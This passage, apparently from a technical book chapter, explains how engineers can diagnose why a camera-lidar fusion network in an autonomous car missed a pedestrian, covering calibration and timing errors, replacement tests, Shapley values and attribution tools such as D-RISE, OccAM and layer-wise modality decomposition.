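One object is not enough to tell these errors apart, because a shift of 17 pixels at 15 metres could come from a rotation of one degree or a mounting error of 26 centimetres. An engineer should therefore start with static objects at several ranges and keep the car parked, so that a delay has no effect. The shifts form a straight line when plotted against 1/Z. The slope gives the mounting error, and the value at 1/Z = 0, which corresponds to an infinitely distant object, gives the rotation. For example, shifts of 24 pixels at 15 metres and 19 pixels at 60 metres correspond to a mounting error of 10 centimetres and a rotation of one degree.

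If the static objects line up, the engineer can look at moving ones. A delay shifts people walking left and people walking right in opposite directions, and it shifts a cyclist more than a pedestrian. Someone walking straight towards the camera hardly shifts.

A moving car makes the test harder to interpret. If the car is turning at 10 degrees per second, it turns one degree during a 0.1-second delay, and every static object shifts by about 17 pixels. In a single frame, this looks the same as a rotated camera. But the shift from a delay reverses when the car turns the other way, and for distant objects it disappears on a straight road. The shift from a rotated camera is constant. A Kalman filter's innovations can be used to distinguish a delay from a constant bias in much the same way, because only the error from a delay changes with speed.

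Small shifts are hard to measure. If a lidar's points are a third of a degree apart, they are about 6 pixels apart on this image, so the engineer can't measure a 3-pixel shift from one object's edge and has to average over many objects.

Agrawal, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System*, used a version of this test beside a school. They checked the spatial calibration on static surroundings, then varied the delay between the lidar's signal and each camera's exposure. For each road user, they calculated the share of lidar points that fell inside that person's or vehicle's outline in the image.

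With delays of 25, 30 and 35 milliseconds for the left camera, the share for pedestrians 30 to 50 metres away was 58%, 56% and 25%. The extra 5 milliseconds probably did not cause the drop at 35 milliseconds, because a pedestrian walks less than a centimetre in that time, a small fraction of a pixel at that distance. Differences between the scenes or errors in the outlines are more likely causes, because Agrawal and colleagues recorded separate short scenes for each delay and a distant pedestrian returns few points. Before attributing a shift to a delay, an engineer should check that the delay is long enough to produce it.

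### Finding the sensor that moved

Projection shows that a camera and a lidar disagree, but not which of them has moved. *FlowCalib* (2026) describes a way to check a lidar without a second sensor. When a car drives straight ahead, static objects should appear to move straight back. If the lidar has turned by one degree, they also appear to drift sideways, by about 17 centimetres for every 10 metres the car travels. *FlowCalib* uses a learned detector to recognize this kind of motion in nuScenes data and can report which axis the lidar has turned around.

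A car can also monitor its calibration while driving. *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to compare camera and lidar features and classify the pair as calibrated or miscalibrated. This classification takes less computing power than estimating the exact error, and it is enough to trigger a recording or a workshop visit.

Other systems estimate a correction and apply it automatically, but a wrong correction would introduce an error into a system that had none. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) therefore proposes applying a correction only if it passes a confidence check. The car should log each correction for later diagnosis, because the workshop's calibration file would no longer show where the software had placed the points.

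### Accurate clocks and wrong pairs

Accurate timestamps can still lead to misalignment. For *CATS-V2V*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic with two cars whose sensor clocks agreed to within a millisecond. Each lidar took 100 milliseconds to complete a rotation, while the cameras took 30 images a second. Software often pairs a lidar sweep with the image whose timestamp is closest, but some points in the sweep are almost 100 milliseconds older than others.

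To compare three ways of choosing the image, the group projected 3D boxes from the lidar data onto the images and measured their overlap with hand-drawn boxes. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

| The chosen image is closest in time to | Average overlap | Objects with at least 0.5 overlap | Average distance between box centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sweep | 0.37 | 39% | 62 pixels |
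| The lidar points in that camera's view | 0.45 | 58% | 50 pixels |
| The points on that particular object | 0.46 | 59% | 50 pixels |

Better pairing raised the share of well-matched objects by half, although the sensors, clocks and calibration stayed the same. An engineer who checked only the clocks would have found nothing wrong. The remaining 50 pixels of error must have another cause, perhaps calibration, annotation errors or the loose fit of a projected 3D box. The results come from a single clip in good conditions, so better pairing may help more or less in other scenes.

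### What a delay does to a fusion network

Song, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *TIMEALIGN*, tested GraphBEV, a fusion network designed to tolerate calibration errors. They gave it current camera images with the previous lidar frame, which was at least 50 milliseconds old. They then added a module that predicts the current lidar features from earlier frames and combines them with the late ones. The table gives average precision on a small set of nuScenes scenes:

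| Class | GraphBEV, current lidar | GraphBEV, late lidar | TimeAlign, current lidar | TimeAlign, late lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 82.3 | 59.5 | 78.9 | 65.6 |
| Truck | 59.5 | 47.7 | 59.7 | 51.3 |
| Bus | 98.0 | 30.6 | 92.7 | 76.9 |
| Pedestrian | 85.8 | 61.3 | 84.0 | 75.9 |

GraphBEV tolerated calibration errors but not a delay. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because a calibration error applies the same transformation to all the lidar points, whereas a delay displaces each moving object differently. The same difference distinguishes the two errors in the projected points.

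TimeAlign recovered more than half of the loss for pedestrians but only about a quarter for cars. Some of the gain may have come from its training, which included late lidar data. The test set was small, so the steep fall for buses may depend on only a few vehicles.

The effect of a delay varies greatly between networks. Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, simulated cars that share sensor data by radio in fog and heavy rain. A lidar-radar network was the most accurate without a delay, but a radar-camera network overtook it at 200 milliseconds and stayed ahead up to 600. Yazgan and colleagues credit the radar-camera network's use of radar speed measurements, but the lidar-radar network used them in a similar way, so this can't be the whole explanation.

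An engineer therefore can't tell from the loss of accuracy how long a delay is, or even whether a delay is the cause, since some fusion networks lose about as much accuracy when cameras are misaligned as when one is missing. The kind of error may be more informative. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) includes examples in which an existing network often drew duplicate or shifted boxes in dense traffic when there were irregular delays of 500 milliseconds between a vehicle and roadside sensors. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres in that time, so late data can show it in a second place. Duplicate boxes around moving vehicles but not parked ones are a good reason to check the timestamps.

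### When the network hides the error

Training a network to cope with misaligned data can hide the fault, just as tolerance of a missing sensor can. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Timely Fusion of Surround Radar/Lidar for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving Systems*, worked with a vehicle detector whose radar produced 4 frames a second and whose lidar produced 20. They wanted to run it on every lidar frame, even when the latest radar frame was old. They retrained it on a mixture of delays and measured its average precision, counting only closely fitting boxes:

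| Delay between radar and lidar | Original network | Trained on mixed delays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| 50 ms | 48.6 | 73.4 |
| 250 ms | 40.7 | 72.6 |

A delay of 50 milliseconds would be obvious in any accuracy test of the original network, but a delay of 250 milliseconds lowers the retrained network's accuracy by less than one point. Xie and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because the retrained network also receives four earlier pairs of frames. It may also have learned to take positions mainly from the lidar. If so, a second fault that weakened the lidar would do more damage than either fault alone, and the engineer might attribute all of the damage to the lidar.

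The same thing happens with resizing. In *SysNoise*, a classifier trained with one resizing method lost 4.4 points when the software resized images by copying the nearest pixel instead. A classifier trained on a random mixture of methods lost only 0.3 points.

A car whose network tolerates misalignment has to measure alignment directly, from logged capture times and projected lidar points. This tolerance also makes it harder to define a preprocessing error. If the training data included delays of up to 250 milliseconds, a delay of 100 milliseconds is consistent with the training pipeline but may still violate the sensor specification.

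Suppose the engineer finds that the timestamps on the camera images from the missed pedestrian's recording are 100 milliseconds late. This error could easily explain the miss if the network was trained only on aligned data, but a network like the retrained one might have missed the pedestrian even with correct timestamps.

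## Testing the network by replacing one part at a time

A fault found in the recording, such as a dirty lidar window, may not have caused the failure. To test whether it did, an engineer can replay the recording with one part replaced by a fault-free one and check whether the pedestrian now appears in the output.

### Repairing one part and running the recording again

Suppose the replay gives a score of 0.28 at the pedestrian's position, just below the reporting threshold of 0.30. The engineer inserts the few lidar points that a clean window would have let through and changes nothing else. If the score rises to 0.60, the network missed the pedestrian because those points were missing. If it stays at 0.28, restoring them wasn't enough.

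A rise to 0.31 would be less convincing, because almost any change to the input might move a score that far. The engineer can check with a sham repair, such as inserting the same points a few metres to one side. If that also raises the score at the pedestrian's position above 0.30, the recovery depends little on the pedestrian's own points.

The opposite test starts from a recording in which the car did detect a similar pedestrian. The engineer deletes the lidar points and checks whether the detection disappears. This shows whether the fault can cause a failure by itself, whereas repairing the failed recording shows whether that failure depended on the fault. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, which works out the results a set of reliability tests would give under each possible fault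 and compares them with the actual results.

An engineer can make four kinds of replacement:

| Part | Replacement | Meaning if the pedestrian appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor's data | A clean or simulated record of the same scene | The sensor's record contributed to the miss | The new data may differ in other ways |
| Preprocessing | The reference pipeline | A preprocessing error contributed | The reference may contain the same error |
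| Network | Another network with the same inputs | The inputs contained enough for a detection | The other network has flaws of its own |
| One modality | Nothing, or a neutral filler | That modality was interfering | The network may never have worked without it |

If a second network also misses the pedestrian, the engineer learns little, because two networks trained on the same data may share a weakness. In *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Hu compares a detector's output with references such as other sensor channels and warns that a wrong reference can produce a wrong diagnosis.

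Confidence scores from different networks may also not be comparable, so 0.6 from one may be weaker evidence than 0.4 from another. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* describes a trial with separate camera, lidar and combined decoders, in which the system kept whichever result had the highest confidence. Average precision was 33.4, compared with 70.3 for a single decoder, because the three decoders' confidence scores were not on a common scale.

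### Crashes that other fusion logic would have avoided

Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, applied this logic to Openpilot, a driver-assistance system. Openpilot uses late fusion, which means it detects the vehicles ahead separately from camera and radar data, then combines the results with a set of rules. Their tool, FusED, searched for crashes in a simulator and reran each one with fusion logic that always chose the sensor output closest to the truth. They counted a crash as a fusion error if it no longer happened in the rerun, and found more than 150 such errors.

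The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes between the two runs. Delays between the simulator and Openpilot varied with the computer's workload and could affect whether the car crashed. Zhong and colleagues therefore made all communication synchronous and repeatable. They then reran 100 crashes and 100 safe drives without changing the fusion logic, and all 200 had the same outcome as before.

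In one crash, a car ahead swerved, hit another car and blocked the road. The radar located it accurately, but the camera network's confidence was 49.9%. Under its rules, Openpilot ignored all vehicles ahead when that confidence was below 50%, so it discarded the radar report. If it had used the report, the car it was driving would have stopped in time. This is a fusion error by the group's definition, but a slightly more confident camera network might also have prevented the crash. A successful replacement identifies one change that would have avoided the failure, and there may be others.

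An unsuccessful replacement is weaker evidence. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss fusion errors, because choosing the best sensor may not prevent a crash that another reasonable fusion method would have avoided. The test also requires the true positions, which are available in a simulator but not in a road recording. As a more realistic check, they improved one of the fusion methods so that it tracked vehicles about to cut in. The improved method avoided 137 of 182 distinct fusion errors without using the true positions.

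The tests covered only late fusion. A network that merges features has no separate sensor reports to choose between, so an engineer has to replace its inputs or the whole network.

In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) replaced the outputs of entire modules in a simulated car. They collected crashes in which only one module had made an error in the last half second, then reran them with that module's output corrected. Correcting perception prevented 89.2% of the crashes they had attributed to it. The figure was 100% for planning and control, but the "correct" output for those modules was to brake immediately, which would prevent many crashes whatever their cause.

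Crashes with only one faulty module may be the exception. Wang and colleagues ran two earlier testing tools, and 237 of the 363 resulting crashes did not fit this description, typically because several modules had made errors. Many errors were also harmless. When the group randomly distorted the perceived boxes by up to 10%, only 3% of previously safe drives failed, and even distortions of up to 50% caused failures in only 19%. An engineer who finds an error in a module therefore still has to show that it contributed to the crash.

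### Replacements unlike the training data

If a replacement is unlike the network's training data, the network may fail for a reason unrelated to the original fault. Removing a modality often has this effect. Liu's BEVFusion, like the networks in the 2022 benchmark, detects almost nothing without lidar points, so an engineer running this test could wrongly conclude that the camera had recorded nothing useful. But CMT, which was trained with sensor data randomly missing, still reaches an average precision of 38.3 on nuScenes without lidar. Removal tests are more informative for networks that were trained with a sensor missing, such as CMT and *MambaFusion*.

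Blacking out part of an image causes a similar problem. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that it pushes image classifiers towards unrelated classes and makes it harder for them to use the visible parts. Vision transformers, which process an image as separate patches, can leave patches out, which greatly reduces the bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) measures the bias by removing features at random and recording how much the overall mix of predictions shifts.

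A more natural replacement is an estimate of what the missing sensor would have recorded. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) predicts a missing modality's features from up to six earlier frames, without changing the detector's weights. Randomly dropping each sensor's data 30% of the time lowered the CMT detector's average precision from 70.1 to 42.9, and ModalPatch raised it to 58.8.

Filling in missing lidar data from earlier frames helps a car through a brief interruption, but it can make a failure harder to diagnose. If the lidar had recorded the pedestrian a moment earlier, the filled-in data would include a trace of them, so the test wouldn't show what the network can do without lidar. If the window had been dirty all day, the earlier frames would have the same gap as the frame they replaced.

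Simulated sensor data can differ from real data in ways that affect a network. *SimULi* (2025), which presents a method for reconstructing a real drive as simulated camera and lidar data, notes that a renderer limited to idealized pinhole cameras creates a significant gap for networks trained on images from real lenses. Many fast simulators have this limitation, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025). The CARLA simulator produces lidar data by tracing rays to surfaces in the scene. If a simulator traced rays without modelling reflectivity, a dark coat would return as many points as a pale one, and the "repaired" point cloud would contain points that even a healthy lidar would have missed.

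Real data from a different camera can also be misleading. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that detectors' average precision fell by an average of 19.6% when the camera setup differed from the one used in training. Images from another car model are therefore a poor substitute for a faulty camera's images.

The engineer can measure this problem by making the same replacement in healthy recordings. Suppose the network detects 100 pedestrians at about 30 metres with real lidar data. If it still detects 97 of them with simulated data, the simulation is probably good enough. If it detects only 60, its failure to detect the missed pedestrian with simulated data proves little.

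### When neither repair is enough

When two faults occur together, repairing only one may not change the network's output. Suppose a simplified network multiplies camera evidence by lidar evidence and reports an object if the product is at least 0.5. A dim image lowers the camera evidence from 0.9 to 0.2, and a calibration error lowers the lidar evidence from 0.9 to 0.3.

| Repair | Calculation | Score | Detected? |
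|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 | No |
| Camera image only | 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.27 | No |
| Calibration only | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 | No |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 | Yes |

Either fault is enough to cause a miss, since the score stays below 0.5 as long as one of them remains. An engineer who tried each repair separately might therefore wrongly rule out both faults. Only testing both repairs together shows that each fault can cause the miss.

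The two faults together cost 0.75 of the score. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide such a loss by averaging each repair's gain over every order in which the engineer could make the repairs:

| Order | Gain from repairing the camera image | Gain from repairing the calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Camera first | 0.27 − 0.06 = 0.21 | 0.81 − 0.27 = 0.54 |
| Calibration first | 0.81 − 0.18 = 0.63 | 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12 |
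| Average | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The shares always add up to the whole loss. With K faults, the gain from a repair made after a set S of other repairs is weighted by |S|!(K − |S| − 1)!/K!, where |S| is the number of repairs in S. With two faults, both weights are one half. The engineer has to test every combination of repairs, which takes 8 runs for three faults and 1,024 for ten.

The dim image has the larger share, but repairing it alone still leaves the pedestrian undetected. The shares also don't show whether one repair would be enough. Two faults could have equal shares in both of the following cases. If both kinds of evidence had fallen to 0.3, the score would be 0.09, and one repair would raise it only to 0.27, so the engineer would need to make both. If both had fallen to 0.6, the score would be 0.36, and either repair would raise it to 0.54, enough for a detection.

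The division also depends on what the engineer measures. If the measure is only whether the network detects the pedestrian, each fault gets half the blame, because the result doesn't change until both faults are repaired. Shapley values divide a loss consistently, but the table of repairs is more useful for deciding what to fix.

### Assigning blame among learned components

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes the same difficulty in an image-captioning system. One component detects likely words, a language model writes 500 possible captions from those words without seeing the image, and a ranker picks the best caption. All three contributed to the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for an image with no blender. The detector wrongly included "blender", though with a low score of 0.57, the language model wrote an implausible sentence,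 and the ranker chose it despite the low score.

The group paid people online to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the system, and had people judge the new captions. They did this for 1,000 images:

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the ranker helped more than improving the detector, which the system's designers had expected to help most. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, so interactions had little net effect on the average. They were strong for some images, though, so an engineer can't rely on an average like this to explain one missed pedestrian.

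A correct repair can make the output worse. One captioning system described a teddy bear on top of a computer, although there was no computer. When people corrected its word list, the system added a person who wasn't there, because its language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses. Similarly, if repairing the lidar data lowers a pedestrian's score, the original data may still have been faulty, since the network may have learned to compensate for such errors.

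In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) attribute this difficulty to missing specifications. In tax software, a programmer can check whether each step gave the right result for its own input, and fixing one step should never make the whole program less correct. A learned component usually has no specification for judging whether each output is right, and its developers expect some errors.

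*SETA* (2026) argues that blaming the first component to fail can be misleading, and instead estimates each component's statistical contribution to a system's failures. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, use language models to analyse recordings from the Apollo driving system without rerunning them. Their method tries to separate the original fault from the errors it passed on, responses that compensated for it and unrelated anomalies. For 77.8% of real bugs, its top five suggestions included the faulty code class.

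These methods need outputs that a person or program can check. Nushi and colleagues could ask people to correct a list of words, but nobody can correct a grid of bird's-eye-view features by hand. For a fusion network, an engineer can more easily replace the whole network with a camera-only network and a lidar-only network in turn.

### Camera and lidar detectors on 400,000 objects

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, on the same scenes from nuScenes, Waymo's dataset and KITTI. For each of about 400,000 annotated objects, they recorded whether both detectors, one or neither found it. A detection counted only if its confidence was at least 0.3 and its box, seen from above, overlapped the true box by more than 0.3.

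The results for the 187,544 objects in the nuScenes validation scenes were:

| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Cars | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Bicycles | 21.3% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 46.0% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |
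| 0–10 m away | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m away | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m away | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m away | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |

Small objects were the most likely to be found only by the camera detector. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 metres, where lidar points are already sparse but images still show enough detail. The lidar detector's detection rate was higher than the camera detector's by 7 percentage points for objects ahead of the car and by 20 points for objects behind it. Cao and colleagues suggest that the rear camera's wider lens may explain the larger gap behind the car.

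Under the overlap rule, a sideways error of 40 centimetres is enough to turn a detection into a miss for a pedestrian whose box is 70 centimetres square. Cameras don't measure distance directly, so the camera detector probably found but misplaced some of the pedestrians counted as missed.

#### Factors that interact

Cao and colleagues then trained a model to predict the four outcomes from properties such as distance, direction, object type and number of lidar points. They used Shapley values to measure how much each property affected the predictions, comparing objects only with others at similar distances. The number of lidar points mattered most within 10 metres, object type between 10 and 30, object size between 30 and 50, and distance beyond 50.

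Objects that were both far away and sparsely covered by lidar were also harder to detect than the sum of the two effects would suggest. This interaction had a strength of 0.087, compared with 0.049 for the entire effect of direction. A simple rule such as "trust the lidar at short range" therefore misses important exceptions.

The model was least reliable at predicting which objects only the camera would find, scoring 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 for those only the lidar would find. One rule the group derived is to trust the camera for pedestrians and cones with fewer than five lidar points, but the rule's confidence is only 54–67%.

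#### A map of expected reliability

The group also built a reliability map. For each cell of the ground-plane grid, it estimates the share of objects each detector would find, based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points. Engineers can inspect these estimates before a car uses them, which they can't do with the weights inside a fusion network.

To test whether the map contained useful information, Cao and colleagues added it to four fusion networks and retrained only the parts that merge the sensors. Average precision rose by 1.3 points for TransFusion, 1.1 for BEVFusion and 0.4 for FUTR3D, but GAFusion's gain of 0.1 was not statistically significant. Retraining BEVFusion in the same way without the map raised its score by only 0.3 points, and using a random map lowered it by 0.2. The map therefore captures something about when each sensor is useful, although the improvement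 is small.

The map has an important limit for diagnosis because it describes the two separate detectors rather than how a fusion network uses its sensors. In a cell with high camera reliability, a camera detector usually succeeds, but the fusion network's output may still not depend on the camera.

#### Dependence on the detectors

The shares also depend on the choice of detectors. With an older camera detector, FCOS3D, 6.4% of pedestrians were camera-only detections, compared with 9.5% for BEVFormer and 13.7% for StreamPETR. The lidar data and images were the same each time, so "camera only" describes what a particular pair of networks found rather than what the sensors recorded.

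Although the percentages varied, the camera-only share was more than twice as high for pedestrians as for cars with all three camera detectors and on all three datasets. But Cao and colleagues measured the effects of distance and the interactions in full only on nuScenes. They did not study false detections, and their model didn't include weather or lighting, which matter for detecting a pedestrian at dusk.

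### What the comparison says about the missed pedestrian

Suppose an engineer runs the same two detectors on the recording of the missed pedestrian. The camera detector finds the pedestrian, but the lidar detector finds nothing, as expected from a point cloud with a gap where the pedestrian stood.

This result fits a dirty lidar window, but it is also fairly common with healthy sensors, since 13.7% of nuScenes pedestrians were camera-only detections. If dirt had hidden every pedestrian from the lidar, the 28.4% that both detectors found would also have been camera-only, bringing the total to 42.1%. A camera-only detection is therefore about three times as likely with a blocked lidar as with a healthy one. If neither detector had found the pedestrian, the ratio would have been only about 1.6 (57.9% to 37.1%), which is weak evidence of a dirty window. These ratios are rough because the data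 include pedestrians at all distances and were mostly recorded in daylight.

The camera detector found the pedestrian that the fusion network missed, so the image contained enough information to detect them. Before attributing the miss to the fusion network's weights, the engineer has to check that both networks received the same prepared image. If the camera detector used its own preprocessing, it may have avoided an error, such as a wrong timestamp or image size, that affected the fusion network.

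If the prepared images match, the engineer can return to the lidar data and insert the missing points. If the fusion network then detects the pedestrian and sham repairs have no effect, the diagnosis should include both the sensor anomaly and the network's dependence on lidar. Either a clean lidar window or a network that made better use of the camera would have prevented the miss.

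## Explanation tools that show which sensor the network used

Attribution methods examine the run that failed, whereas replacing a sensor's data shows how the network behaves with different inputs. These methods score each input, such as a pixel, a lidar point or a whole modality, by how much it contributed to the output. An engineer could use these scores to compare how much the camera and the lidar influenced the network's low score at the missed pedestrian's position.

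### Four ways to calculate a contribution

A gradient map shows how much the output would change if each input value changed slightly. Software computes it with one extra pass backwards through the network. Grad-CAM, a common variant, stops at an intermediate layer and produces a coarser map.

Occlusion methods hide part of the input, run the network again and record how far the output falls. They don't need access to the network's internal values, but they take many runs.

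Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the units in the previous layer according to how much each one contributed. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input, keeping the total constant. SHAP estimates Shapley values, the same averages used earlier to divide a lost score between two repairs, but for inputs instead of repairs.

These methods can disagree even about a single unit. Suppose a unit adds a camera feature of 0.9 to a lidar feature of 0.3, subtracts 1, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Its output is 0.2.

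| Method | Calculation | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of change in the feature | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | Fall in output when the feature becomes zero | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LRP, with the constant shared equally | Feature minus 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| SHAP | Average gain over both orders of adding the features | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, but LRP shows the lidar counting against the output, while the other three methods give the sensors equal scores. An engineer therefore has to know what a tool calculates before interpreting its map.

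### Maps for detectors and lidar points

Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers, which only have to name what an image contains. A detector also has to locate each object. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, a tool that takes location into account. D-RISE hides about half of the image with a random mask and compares the boxes the detector then proposes with the box the engineer wants to explain. It scores each proposed box by multiplying its overlap with the original box by the similarity of their class probabilities and, if the detector provides it, by the detector's confidence that the proposed box contains an object. D-RISE repeats this with 5,000 masks and adds them up, weighting each by its best score, to show which parts of the image support the original box.

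An engineer can draw the box around a missed pedestrian instead of using one from the detector. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that gradient methods can't explain a missed object because there is no detection to start from. This is less of a problem for a network with a centre map, because the map has a score for every cell, including the one where the pedestrian stood.

In one image studied by Petsiuk and colleagues, a detector missed a backpack, but the D-RISE map highlighted its straps. They take this as a sign that the network had found useful features and lost the object later, perhaps while removing duplicate boxes. If the map had highlighted nothing, they would suspect that the network had never learned the features. But an image too dark or blurred to show the straps could also produce an empty map, so this test doesn't separate a model flaw from a sensor anomaly.

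Newer tools examine joint effects and need fewer runs of the detector. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) shows a detector mistaking a horse for a bird. Its method highlighted both the horse's body and a tree outside the bounding box, while the other methods missed the tree. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) also traces some errors to the background around an object. *PhaseWin* (2026) speeds up this kind of search. On misclassified objects in a standard photo collection, it needed about 477 runs, versus 10,100 for an exhaustive step-by-step search, and its maps were nearly as good. For undetected objects, search-based maps were much more informative than maps from gradients or random masks.

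All these tools explain camera images. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022), in *OccAM's Laser*, presented what they believe was the first method for scoring individual points in lidar detection. Gradients are hard to use with lidar detectors, partly because some have a preprocessing step that gradients can't pass through. OccAM therefore removes points at random. It groups them into 20-centimetre cubes, shifts the grid for every run, and keeps or removes all the points in a cube together. It removes a larger share of the cubes near the car, because a distant object has so few points that it would otherwise vanish in almost every run. A point's score is the average quality of the detection in the runs that included it. Analysing one point cloud took 3,000 runs, or about 50 seconds on a desktop computer.

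The maps showed that pedestrian detection depended mainly on the outline of the head and shoulders, and car detection partly on reflective licence plates. When a detector mistook a rubbish container for a car, the map highlighted the container's upper rear edge, which resembled a roof rail. The detector also reported some boxes that contained no lidar points, which Schinagl and colleagues traced to distinctive gaps in the points on the ground.

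OccAM can only score points that the lidar recorded. The problem in the missed pedestrian's recording is a gap where there should have been points, so OccAM cannot score it.

An engineer also needs to compare how much the network relies on each sensor. Hiding all of one sensor's data gives a rough comparison, but a network that never trained without that sensor may fail just because the input is unfamiliar. A few networks have a built-in indicator. In *Li-ViP3D++*, a learned gate weights the image and lidar data for each road user, and engineers can inspect the weights. But the sensor with the larger weight can still contribute less if its feature values are small. An image feature of 0.1 with a weight of 0.8 adds 0.08, while a lidar feature of 2 with a weight of 0.2 adds 0.4.

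### Splitting the output by sensor

In a linear network, an engineer could run each sensor's features through separately, and the results would add up to the full output. Real fusion networks aren't linear, but Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, found a way to make a trained network linear for one frame at a time. They tested it mainly on SimpleBEV, a network that marks which cells of the ground plane vehicles occupy.

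Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition (LMD) runs the network twice. In the first pass, the network processes the frame as usual, with data from every sensor. Most of its nonlinearity comes from activation functions, which transform each value between layers. For each one, the software stores the ratio

c = output / input.

ReLU, the most common activation function, passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its ratio is 1 if the unit was active and 0 if it wasn't. The software also stores the variance that some normalization layers calculate from the current frame. Other normalization layers use fixed statistics from training, so they need no extra storage.

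In the second pass, the software replaces every activation function with multiplication by its stored ratio, and uses the stored variances for normalization. The network now only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds constants. The camera and radar features can go through it separately, and the constants form a third part, called the bias part. For every output value,

output = camera part + radar part + bias part.

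The unit in the table above had an input and an output of 0.2, so its ratio is 1 and it passes on the camera part of 0.9, the lidar part of 0.3 and the bias part of −1 unchanged. If the next layer doubles its input and adds 0.1, the output is 0.5, made up of 1.8 from the camera, 0.6 from the lidar and −1.9 from the constants. These parts add up exactly to the output, unlike those from an explanation that approximates the network with a simpler model.

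The software can split the values at every layer after the merge in the same way. Park and colleagues also combined LMD with Grad-CAM to map where the radar's features mattered to the output.

### What the replacement test shows

To test the separation, Park and colleagues replaced one sensor's data with data from an unrelated nuScenes frame and kept the stored ratios from the original frame. The replaced sensor's part should change and the other sensor's part should not. They measured this with a correlation, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones:

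| Network | Replaced data | Replaced sensor's part, before and after | Other sensor's part, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera | Radar | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Radar and camera | Camera | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Lidar and camera | Lidar | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Lidar and camera | Camera | 0.44 | 1.00 |

For the radar-camera network without LMD, the two figures in the last column would have been 0.76 and 0.22.

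The perfect scores confirm that the arithmetic keeps the sensors apart, but they don't establish that the ratios give each sensor the right amount of credit. Once the ratios are fixed, the camera part doesn't depend on the radar data, so replacing the radar data can't change it. If the network had received different radar data, different units would have been active and the camera part would have changed too. The stored ratios may also explain the 0.44 in the last row, because they still carry the pattern of the original scene when the camera images come from another one.

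More than one exact split is possible, because engineers can divide the constants among the parts in different ways without changing the total. When Park and colleagues divided the constants of one type of normalization layer equally, the radar part's correlation after radar replacement rose from 0.15 to 0.50. They prefer the rules that separate the sensors most clearly, which is a reasonable choice.

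The comparison with SHAP has a similar weakness. The group compared SHAP alone with a combination in which LMD split the output and SHAP then divided the bias part among the sensors. They replaced the data from one or two sensors and checked whether the scores of the remaining sensor stayed the same. The correlations were 0.67 to 0.72 for SHAP and 0.88 to 0.96 for the combination. But if a camera feature matters only when the lidar confirms it, its score should change with the lidar data, so some of SHAP's instability may accurately describe the network.

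LMD has a clearer advantage in cost:

| Method | What it scores | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | Image pixels | 5,000 |
| OccAM | Lidar points | 3,000 |
| SHAP, by sensor | Whole sensors | 4 for two sensors, 8 for three |
| LRP | Individual inputs | 2 forward and 1 backward |
| LMD | Whole sensors | 2 |

With two or three sensors, LMD takes only a few runs fewer than SHAP. It takes thousands fewer than the occlusion methods, but those methods produce much more detailed maps.

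### When a unit switches off

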